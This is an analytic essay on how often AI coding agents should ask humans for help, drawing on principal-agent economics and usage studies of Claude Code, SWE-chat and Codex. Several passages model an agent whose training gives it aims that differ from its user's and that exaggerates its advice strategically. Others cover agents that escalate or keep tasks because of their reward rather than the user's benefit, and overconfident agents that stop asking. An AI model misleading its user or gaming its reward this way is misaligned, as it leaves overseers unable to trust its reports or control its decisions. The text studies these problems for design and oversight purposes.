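Even when the agent does ask, the person who approves its request may not really be making the decision. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. In their model, a principal (the boss) and an agent (the subordinate) each try to learn which of several projects is best. The principal can overrule the agent but may not know enough to do so sensibly. Before the cost of her own effort, her expected payoff is

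E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B.

Here B is the value of her favorite project, E is the chance that she comes to understand the options, e is the chance that the agent does, and α is the share of B she can expect from the project the agent would choose.

Suppose B = $100, E = 30%, e = 90% and α = 80%. She chooses for herself in 30% of cases. In another 63%, she doesn't understand the options but the agent does, so she approves the agent's proposal. This brings her $80 on average, whereas rejecting it would bring nothing and choosing at random could be disastrous. Her expected payoff is $30.00 + $50.40 = $80.40. She approves every project that goes ahead, but the agent has real authority over about two-thirds of them.

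The human has less reason to study the options when the agent is good. In the example, each percentage point she adds to E is worth (1 − αe) × $1, or 28 cents. If e rises to 99% and α to 95%, each point is worth only 6 cents. She will therefore understand less of what an agent proposes when relying on it seems safer.

Aghion and Tirole identify further conditions that shift real authority to subordinates. A principal with many subordinates has less attention for each, and one who faces an urgent decision is more likely to approve a proposal without fully checking it. Easier approvals could also leave a principal with less attention for each request. A one-click button saves the time spent typing "yes" but not the time spent understanding the request. If a company responds to the button by requiring more approvals, the human may formally approve more requests but make fewer of the actual decisions.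 Something similar may have happened to the code reviewers described earlier, whose approvals without comment roughly doubled.

### Approvals that the human can check

In the main version of the model, the principal can reasonably approve a project without understanding it because the agent's favorite project never harms her. Aghion and Tirole also consider a case in which one of the projects the agent might propose would harm her. If the agent can provide evidence that she can verify, she should approve only after that evidence rules out the harmful project. She doesn't have to find out which of the remaining projects is best.

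A user whose agent wants to delete files could likewise require proof of a recent backup. Checking the backup takes much less time than judging whether each file is still useful, so the user spends less time helping the agent. The approval still protects them from the worst outcome, which is permanently losing a file they need.

The principal can also let the agent act first and step in later. Suppose reversing a project costs $50. She will reverse it if a better one would have earned her an extra $200, but not if it would have earned an extra $20. The agent can then decide small matters itself without knowing which ones she considers small. This suits an agent that edits files under version control, where a user can restore the old version, but not one that sends confidential documents to a stranger, because nobody can reverse that.

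Aghion and Tirole decide which choices to reserve for the principal by comparing how much each side stands to gain from control. The principal should keep decisions that matter a great deal to her and on which the agent would probably choose differently. They observe that a company's headquarters often keeps control of advertising and union bargaining, while the divisions decide on purchasing and manufacturing.

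They also find that a subordinate who expects to be overruled puts less effort into finding good projects. A principal can therefore benefit from taking on more subordinates than she can supervise closely, because they then know that she won't interfere much. This argument depends on subordinates having something to gain from their own projects, and it is unclear whether it applies to AI agents.

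### Advice from an agent with different aims

In Garicano's model, workers want what the firm wants, so they ask honest questions. An agent whose training has given it somewhat different aims can influence the answer it gets by how it describes a problem. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, finds that a principal should let a better-informed agent decide, rather than ask it for information, unless their conflict is large relative to the principal's own uncertainty.

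An example based on Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's standard model of such advice shows why. The best advertising budget for a product is equally likely to be any amount between $0 and $100. The agent knows the best amount, but its training leads it to aim $10 higher. If the user lets it decide, the budget is always $10 too high.

If the user asks for the best amount instead, the agent has a reason to exaggerate. The user knows this and would discount any exact figure, which gives the agent a reason to exaggerate further. The most it can credibly convey is whether the best amount is above or below $30. The user then spends the midpoint of that range, which is $65 if the amount is above $30 and $15 if it is below. An agent that knows the best amount is $30 would aim for $40, which is halfway between $15 and $65, so it has no reason to mislead the user about which range the amount is in.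 The root-mean-square error is about $18, compared with $10 if the agent decides.

If the agent aims $30 too high, it can't credibly convey anything. The user does best to ignore it and spend $50. The typical error is then about $29, slightly less than the $30 error from letting the agent decide.

Messages take no time or effort in this example, so making them easier to send can't help. Information is lost because the user has no reason to believe a precise answer. A company whose agent asks uninformative questions should first find out which of these problems it has, because a better interface would help only if the questions take too long to read or answer.

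Dessein also finds that keeping a veto usually makes the principal worse off unless the conflict is extreme. *Accept or Reject* reaches a different result for yes-or-no decisions, which include most approval prompts. If the principal has no information of her own, asking the agent for a recommendation leads to the same outcome as letting the agent decide. The agent recommends acceptance in some cases that are unfavorable to the principal, but also in enough favorable ones that she still does better by agreeing.

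These results concern principals who know how their agent's aims differ from their own, but the user of an AI agent may not know this. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof point out that delegation can lose its advantage when the conflict between principal and agent depends on something only the agent knows.

They tested this situation on people. A manager had to choose between projects A, B and C, and only the worker knew which was best. In three of four possible cases, the manager and the worker wanted the same project. In the fourth, the manager earned most from A and the worker from C, with B as a compromise. The manager could choose after hearing from the worker or let the worker choose from a permitted list.

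If there is a 60% chance that the two agree, their payoffs imply that the manager earns an average of 60 points by permitting all three projects, 64 by permitting only A, and 70 by permitting A and B. Permitting A and B lets the worker use some private knowledge but rules out the project that is worst for the manager when they disagree. A user could similarly let an agent choose freely among actions that are never disastrous and forbid the rest.

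The participants imposed tighter limits when conflict was more likely. But many managers kept the decision and relied on workers' messages instead, and Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof found no clear relationship between this choice and the likelihood of conflict. Workers almost always told the truth when interests agreed, so their messages were more useful than the simplest versions of the theory predict. But they distorted the truth when interests conflicted, which is when the manager needed protection.

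### Passing on the wrong cases

The way a firm rewards referrals can also lead workers to keep problems they should pass on, or the reverse. In *Referrals*, Garicano and Santos study markets in which a person who examines a case knows its value and can sell the case to someone else.

Suppose a junior lawyer can earn $5,000 from a small injury claim and $20,000 from a large one. A trial specialist would earn $50,000 from the large claim but should not spend time on small ones. To get the large claim, the specialist has to offer more than $20,000. At that price, the junior lawyer will also refer small claims and describe them as large, so no fixed price makes the lawyer refer only large claims.

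The problem disappears when specialists refer cases to junior lawyers. A specialist can sell a small claim to a junior lawyer for a fixed price and will gladly keep the large ones.

The junior lawyer could instead take a share of what the specialist earns, as lawyers do in New York's market for injury claims. The junior lawyer then earns little from referring a small claim and has less to gain from misdescribing it. But the specialist keeps only part of the proceeds, so has less reason to work hard, and can put in little effort and blame the poor result on the claim. Garicano and Santos show that these two problems become worse as good cases become more valuable. Above a certain value, the junior lawyer keeps the case, although it is the kind the specialist should handle.

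Partnerships can solve this because the partners agree in advance on who takes which cases and how to divide all their income. A lawyer who has already promised to share the income from every case has less reason to hold on to a large one. If the large cases are valuable enough, a partnership can allocate cases in the best way with no loss of effort. If they are less valuable, sharing income also weakens the lawyers' effort on the cases they keep.

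In markets for advice, it is also hard to judge how difficult a question is and how much an expert knows, as Fuchs, Garicano and Rayo (2014) point out in *Optimal Contracting and the Organization of Knowledge*. Paying for each answer is generally inefficient, because people with middling knowledge who would do better to work alone can't be kept out of the market. They are poor customers for an expert who charges a fixed fee, since the questions they can't answer tend to be hard. The remedy is a contract that resembles a firm, in which the experts keep what the group earns after paying the others according to incentives agreed in advance.

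An AI agent doesn't sell its cases, but its training can create similar incentives. Suppose it gets a reward of 1 for solving a task alone, nothing for failing, and 0.5 for escalating. It will then escalate whenever its chance of success is below 50%, regardless of how much the human could add:

| Task | Agent's chance of success | Human's chance of success | Improvement from asking | Agent's choice |
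|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 45% | 5 points | Escalate |
| B | 60% | 99% | 39 points | Keep |

The agent refers task A to the human, who can hardly help with it, and keeps task B. The fixed reward, like the fixed price for a legal case, is the same whether or not the referral is useful.

Rewarding the agent for the final result, whoever produces it, and subtracting the cost of asking would correct this. If an error costs $100 and a question costs $10, asking gains $5 on task A and $39 on task B before the cost of the question, so the agent should escalate only B. To work this out, the agent needs to know how good both it and the human are at each kind of task.

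The reward also determines whether the agent responds to the helping cost. If the cost of a question falls to $4, an agent rewarded for the final result will start escalating task A too. An agent with a fixed reward of 0.5 will continue to escalate A and keep B until someone changes the reward.

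## How often deployed agents ask, and what this says about the model

Training can leave an agent indifferent to the price of a question, so theory alone can't show how agents in daily use behave. Usage records might. The theory predicts more questions when answers become quicker or work becomes less predictable, and fewer when knowledge becomes cheaper or human time dearer. But the records mix three ways in which a person gets involved:

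- The agent asks a question because it lacks something or isn't sure.
- A rule makes the agent wait for approval, however sure it is.
- The user interrupts the agent, which may not have noticed a problem.

Only the first is escalation in the sense used in Garicano's model. An approval depends on who has the right to decide, and an interruption means the user found the exception before the agent did.

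### Claude Code in late 2025

Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy covers interactive Claude Code sessions and almost a million individual actions by agents its customers built. In a sample of 500,000 sessions, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Users also interrupted it more often on complex tasks, but the increase was smaller.

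Complex work is probably less predictable, so the theory predicts the right direction. But a complex task also contains more decisions. If a simple task involves 10 decisions and a complex one 30, an agent that asks about 1% of decisions will ask three times as many questions on the complex task, even though it escalates the same share. Anthropic adds that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

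Overall human involvement, by contrast, fell as tasks became more complex. Among the customers' agents, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because the classifier sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many steps. A measure that combined questions and approvals could therefore hide both trends.

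Among Anthropic staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. One would expect fewer interventions when knowledge becomes easier to acquire, because the agent can settle more by itself. The higher success rate makes it less likely that people had just stopped correcting it. But the success figure covers only the hardest tasks, and Claude judged both the difficulty and the success. The staff also had four more months of practice in giving instructions, which may explain some of the drop.

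The study also compares users by experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this share exceeds 40%. Interruptions rise too, from 5% of turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9% among experienced users. (A turn is the work an agent does in response to one message.)

Neither figure measures how often the agent chose to ask. They show users replacing approvals with supervision, which can save a lot of time. If a turn contains ten actions and each approval takes five seconds, approving them all takes 50 seconds. A one-minute interruption in 9% of turns averages about five seconds per turn. Users who value their time highly have good reason to switch, although this calculation leaves out any time they spend watching the agent.

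Trust or the default settings may explain the switch equally well. Claude Code required manual approval by default, so part of the rise comes from people eventually changing that setting. The comparison also covers only people who signed up after September 19, 2025. Someone had to average about five sessions a day to reach 750 by the time the study came out, and such heavy users may have differed from the others from the start.

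### What the agent stops for

The reasons why Claude Code stops suggest that only some of its requests would respond to a lower helping cost:

| Reason for stopping | Share | What could make the stop unnecessary |
|---|---|---|
| Offer a choice between approaches | 35% | Knowledge of the user's preferences |
| Get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Tools to run the tests itself |
| Clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | A fuller request |
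| Get missing passwords or other access | 12% | Access granted in advance |
| Get approval before an action | 11% | A different rule |

An agent that lacks a password has to ask for it, however much of the user's time that takes. But it can choose between two workable designs on its own, so whether it should offer the user that choice depends on how much of their time the question takes. These percentages show how the agent's stops divide among the reasons, not how often it stops.

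Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. If that share also holds for experienced users, who interrupt 9% of turns, they volunteer such information in about 3% of turns. Some of it must be information that the agent should have asked for. Another 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and a better policy for asking questions would prevent few of these.

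### Counting menus in SWE-chat

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish logs of their work with coding agents. The first release, in April 2026, contained about 6,000 sessions from just over 200 code repositories. Claude Code asked a question in 1.4% of turns. Users interrupted it in about 5% of turns and pushed back after 39%, by correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting that something was broken.

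The rate of questions ranged from 1.1% to 2.6% depending on who wrote the code, and was lowest when the agent wrote nearly all of it. Users who hand over all the coding may care less about how the agent does it, which would leave fewer preferences to ask about.

These figures count how often the agent used its question menu, so they leave out questions at the end of an ordinary reply. This may explain why SWE-chat and Anthropic's study disagree. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, while in SWE-chat's April data users interrupted more than three times as often as the agent asked. Anthropic had Claude read the sessions and sort the reasons for stopping, which can also pick up questions in plain text. The two studies also had different groups of users.

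The measured rate depends heavily on the sample. By September, SWE-chat had more than three times as many sessions as in the earlier release, from 707 repositories, and Claude Code's rate was about 3%. Baumann and colleagues found that the rate stayed fairly stable from January to September, so the difference between the releases probably comes from the added developers and projects, or from a change in counting. That difference is about as large as the one Anthropic found between the simplest and the most complex tasks, so comparing rates across datasets provides little evidence about the theory.

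In the September data, agents also asked more often when users wanted code written or changed (6.8% of turns) than when they wanted it explained or tested (2.7%). Writing new code requires choices that explaining it doesn't, so the difference fits the idea that many questions are about preferences.

An escalation rate can stay stable even when the factors that should determine it change. In the version of the theory where every problem must be solved, the best escalation share is c/(hλW), where W is the price of human time. If the learning cost c fell by 40%, the time per answer h fell by 20% and the predictability of the work λ fell by 25%, the best share would stay the same, since 0.6/(0.8 × 0.75) = 1. An agent that ignored all these costs could also have a stable rate.

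Users pushed back in 39% of turns, about 28 times as often as the agent used its menu. This is harder to reconcile with the theory, in which workers always recognize what they can't solve. Not every pushback means the agent should have asked a question, because users also change their minds, and a simple coding mistake might not have given the agent any reason to ask. The language model that labeled the pushback agreed with human labels in only 79% of test cases. Even so, users find many problems that the agent hasn't raised.

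Some interruptions look more like answers to a question from the agent. In 14.7% of interrupted turns in the September data, the agent had just finished a plan and was about to start work, although that step makes up only 0.1% of all its actions. A user who redirects the agent at that point corrects it before it has changed any code. The plan is in effect one large question to the user, and counting only menus leaves it out.

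SWE-chat is also missing some of the worst sessions, because developers who abandon an agent's work never commit the log. About 16% of its sessions come from the company that makes the logging tool.

### An escalation rate in a simulation

Researchers have begun to treat these rates as facts about escalation. Herbold (2026), in *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?*, simulates teams of developers and agents to find the cheapest combination. Citing SWE-chat, Herbold assumes that the most capable agents escalate 1% of the time, the middle group 2% and the least capable 3%.

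The range matches the April figures of 1.1% to 2.6% after rounding, but the simulation uses it differently. In SWE-chat, the range covers different kinds of session, all with Claude Code, so it provides no evidence that more capable agents ask less.

The unit also differs, because SWE-chat counts turns and Herbold applies the rate to completed pieces of work, such as a feature or a bug fix. If a feature takes four turns and the agent asks in 1.4% of turns, the chance of at least one question is 5.5%. At the September rate of 3%, the chance is 11.5%.

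Finally, an escalation in the simulation means that the agent couldn't finish the work alone, and a developer then needs as long to resolve it as to build a feature. That is two hours for a developer of medium skill. Herbold points out that nobody has measured this time. A user who picks an answer from a menu may need only a minute:

| | Escalations per feature | Time for each | Human time per feature |
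|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, middle group | 0.02 | 2 hours | 2.4 minutes |
| Menu questions, four turns at 3% | 0.12 | 1 minute | 7 seconds |

The simulation would then have too few questions but about 20 times too much time spent answering them. If agents also get stuck in ways that take hours to fix, the count of menus doesn't measure how often this happens. The mistake may not change the simulation's main results, because bugs that reach users dominate its costs. But these rates can't be used to learn how escalation changes with an agent's ability.

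### More agents for each person

When one person runs several agents, each minute of that person's attention becomes more valuable. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) analyzed data from Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other office work. They found that more than 10% of users run three or more agents at once at some point each week, and that weekly active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026.

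According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), the company's heaviest internal users, those at the 99th percentile, regularly generated more than 60 hours of agent work a day by June 2026. Sixty hours is equivalent to six agents running for ten hours each. If each agent asked one three-minute question an hour, the user would spend three hours a day answering.

In the theory, people in this position should teach their agents more so that the agents ask less. There is some sign of this in Codex, where 26.6% of users use skills, which are reusable instructions for complex workflows. A skill makes agents easier to teach, because the user explains a workflow once and any number of agents can follow it. But people may write skills for more consistent results, whether or not they are short of time.

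The work has also become harder. Johnston and colleagues estimate that the share of individual users who submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold from the start of 2026. OpenAI reports that the share had reached 25.6% by May, but calls such estimates directional because a language model made them. Longer tasks should produce more questions if they are less predictable, while scarcer attention and better instructions should produce fewer. The growth in parallel agents therefore doesn't imply a fall in the number of questions.

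Some people manage the requests they get instead of reducing them. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* cites an internal study at Anthropic by Wilmers and colleagues (2026), in which employees build tools to triage competing requests from their agents. Such a tool makes sense when human time is scarce. It also means that fewer questions reach the employee than the agents send, whereas the theory treats the two numbers as the same. If agents send 50 questions and the tool settles 20 of them, the employee sees only 30, although the agents depend on help as much as before.

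### What experts add

A user's expertise could raise or lower the number of questions an agent asks. An expert can answer faster, which lowers the helping cost and makes asking more worthwhile. But they can also put more of what the agent needs into the first message, which leaves it less to ask about.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Claude rated how much each user seemed to know about the task. The agent typically took about five actions in response to a message from a novice and about twelve in response to one from an expert. Sessions with novices ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher.

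Longer stretches of work suggest that better instructions matter more than faster answers, but the effect is smaller than the raw increase from five actions to twelve, which is 140%. After adjusting for the kind of work, its value, the user's occupation and other differences, each step up the five-point scale adds 9% to the number of actions, or 41% over four steps. The number of actions also depends on how users divide up their work, so it doesn't measure how rarely the agent asks.

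In the same study, users made on average about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it is finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. The agent seems to settle even unusual technical problems in these sessions, while the user makes quite ordinary choices about the goal. Under management by exception, the agent would instead settle common problems and the user rare ones. The division in these sessions fits the view that the user is mainly an expert on what they want.

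### Four reasons for fewer questions

Suppose a company's agent makes 1,000 decisions a month. It turns to a person for 60 of them and gets 20 of the others wrong. The next month it turns to a person only 30 times. The number of errors depends on what happened to the other 30 decisions:

| Cause | The 30 decisions that no longer reach a person | Total errors |
|---|---|---|
| Better knowledge | The agent has learned the right answers | 20 or fewer |
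| Dearer attention | The agent guesses where it is most confident and is right 80% of the time | 26 |
| Overconfidence | The agent no longer notices its doubtful cases and is right half the time | 35 |
| Changed default | Software approves actions that a person used to approve, and the person would have refused 7% of them | 22 |

If a question costs $5 and an error costs $20, the company saves $150 on questions in every row. When attention is more expensive, the six extra errors cost $120, so guessing was worthwhile. With overconfidence, the 15 extra errors cost $300, so the company is worse off even though the agent looks equally independent.

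A recent change to Claude Code resembles the case in the table's last row. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that, on most plans, an automated check now reviews the agent's actions, so the user no longer has to approve each one. The check allows safe actions and blocks risky ones, and Claude then looks for another route. A company that counted every stop would see the count fall sharply when the default changed, even though the agent had learned nothing. The 7% in the table comes from Resilient Cyber's newsletter article *The human in the loop illusion*, which puts the approval rate for agents' requests at 93%.

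Agents make more errors both when users have less attention to spare and when the agents are overconfident, so we can't tell which is the cause from errors alone. Interruptions don't settle it either. Users are likely to interrupt an overconfident agent more often, but only if they are watching it, and someone who runs six agents watches each of them less.

### Changing only the price of an answer

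In all these records, the agents, the tasks, the users and the settings changed together, so none of them isolates the helping cost. An experiment could do so by varying the cost of an answer at random and keeping everything else the same:

1. Prepare tasks with known gaps. Some of the missing facts are available only from the user and others are in the files. Include complete tasks, where no question is necessary, and actions that need approval under a rule.
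2. Use one version of the agent with the same instructions, tools and files throughout, and clear its memory before each task.
3. Give each run a random price per answer, for example nothing, $1 or $5. State it in a sentence that is otherwise identical and subtract it from the agent's score, along with a fixed loss for each error.
4. Let a script give the same correct answers after the same delay at every price, so that neither their quality nor the wait changes.
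5. Count questions and requests for approval separately, as shares of the decisions in the task. Record the errors among the decisions that the agent makes alone.

The results would look different for each kind of agent:

| Agent | When answers are free | When answers are expensive |
|---|---|---|
| Knows most of the answers | Few questions, few errors | Few questions, few errors |
| Overconfident | Few questions, many errors | Few questions, many errors |
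| Responds to the price | Many questions, few errors | Fewer questions, more errors |
| Follows an approval rule | Asks for every required approval | Asks for every required approval |

The runs with free answers separate knowledge from overconfidence, because an agent that still doesn't ask can't be trying to save anyone's time. Comparing free with expensive answers shows whether the agent takes the price into account. If it does, it should first drop the questions where it is most confident in its own answer. To check this, the experimenters could ask a separate copy of the agent for its confidence at the same point, so that the request doesn't prompt the original agent to ask a question.

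The price of asking could also be given as minutes of the user's time and an hourly rate. Six minutes at $50 an hour and three minutes at $100 an hour both cost $5, so an agent that weighs the total cost should ask equally often. An agent that reacts only to the number of minutes would adjust well to an interface that made questions quicker to answer, but would ignore a rise in the value of its user's time.

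To find out why an agent's question rate fell after an update, a company could run the old and new versions on the same tasks with the same penalties for asking. If the new version asks less at every penalty level and makes fewer errors, it can do more of the tasks without help. If it asks less and makes more errors even when there is no penalty, it has become overconfident. If the two versions behave alike, the drop came from a change in the users, the tasks or the settings, and the company can test the settings by switching between the old and new defaults.

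Planted gaps keep the experiment to a manageable size. In ordinary work, where an agent asks in about 3% of turns, roughly 5,300 turns are needed at each price for the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise to 4%. If the agent asks about planted gaps 40% of the time, fewer than 400 gaps at each price give the same chance of detecting a rise to 50%. Both figures assume independent observations, so several gaps in one task would count for less than the same number in separate tasks.

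In the question-answering experiment described earlier, models often asked for help even though asking lowered their scores. That experiment varied the penalty for waiting in a similar way, but it didn't test agents in the middle of long tasks, where a wrong guess can spoil later work.

This experiment measures only how the agent responds with the knowledge it already has. Garicano mainly predicts that a firm that can get quick answers will later teach its workers less. A second stage could test that. The experimenters would randomly assign each team a quick or slow way to answer its agents' questions, and let the teams revise their agents' instructions however they liked for several months. They would then test all the agents on the same tasks at the same price. If the agents from teams with quick answers asked more, their teams had taught them less. Without this second stage, the experiment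 would miss these extra questions and could overstate how much time quick answers save.
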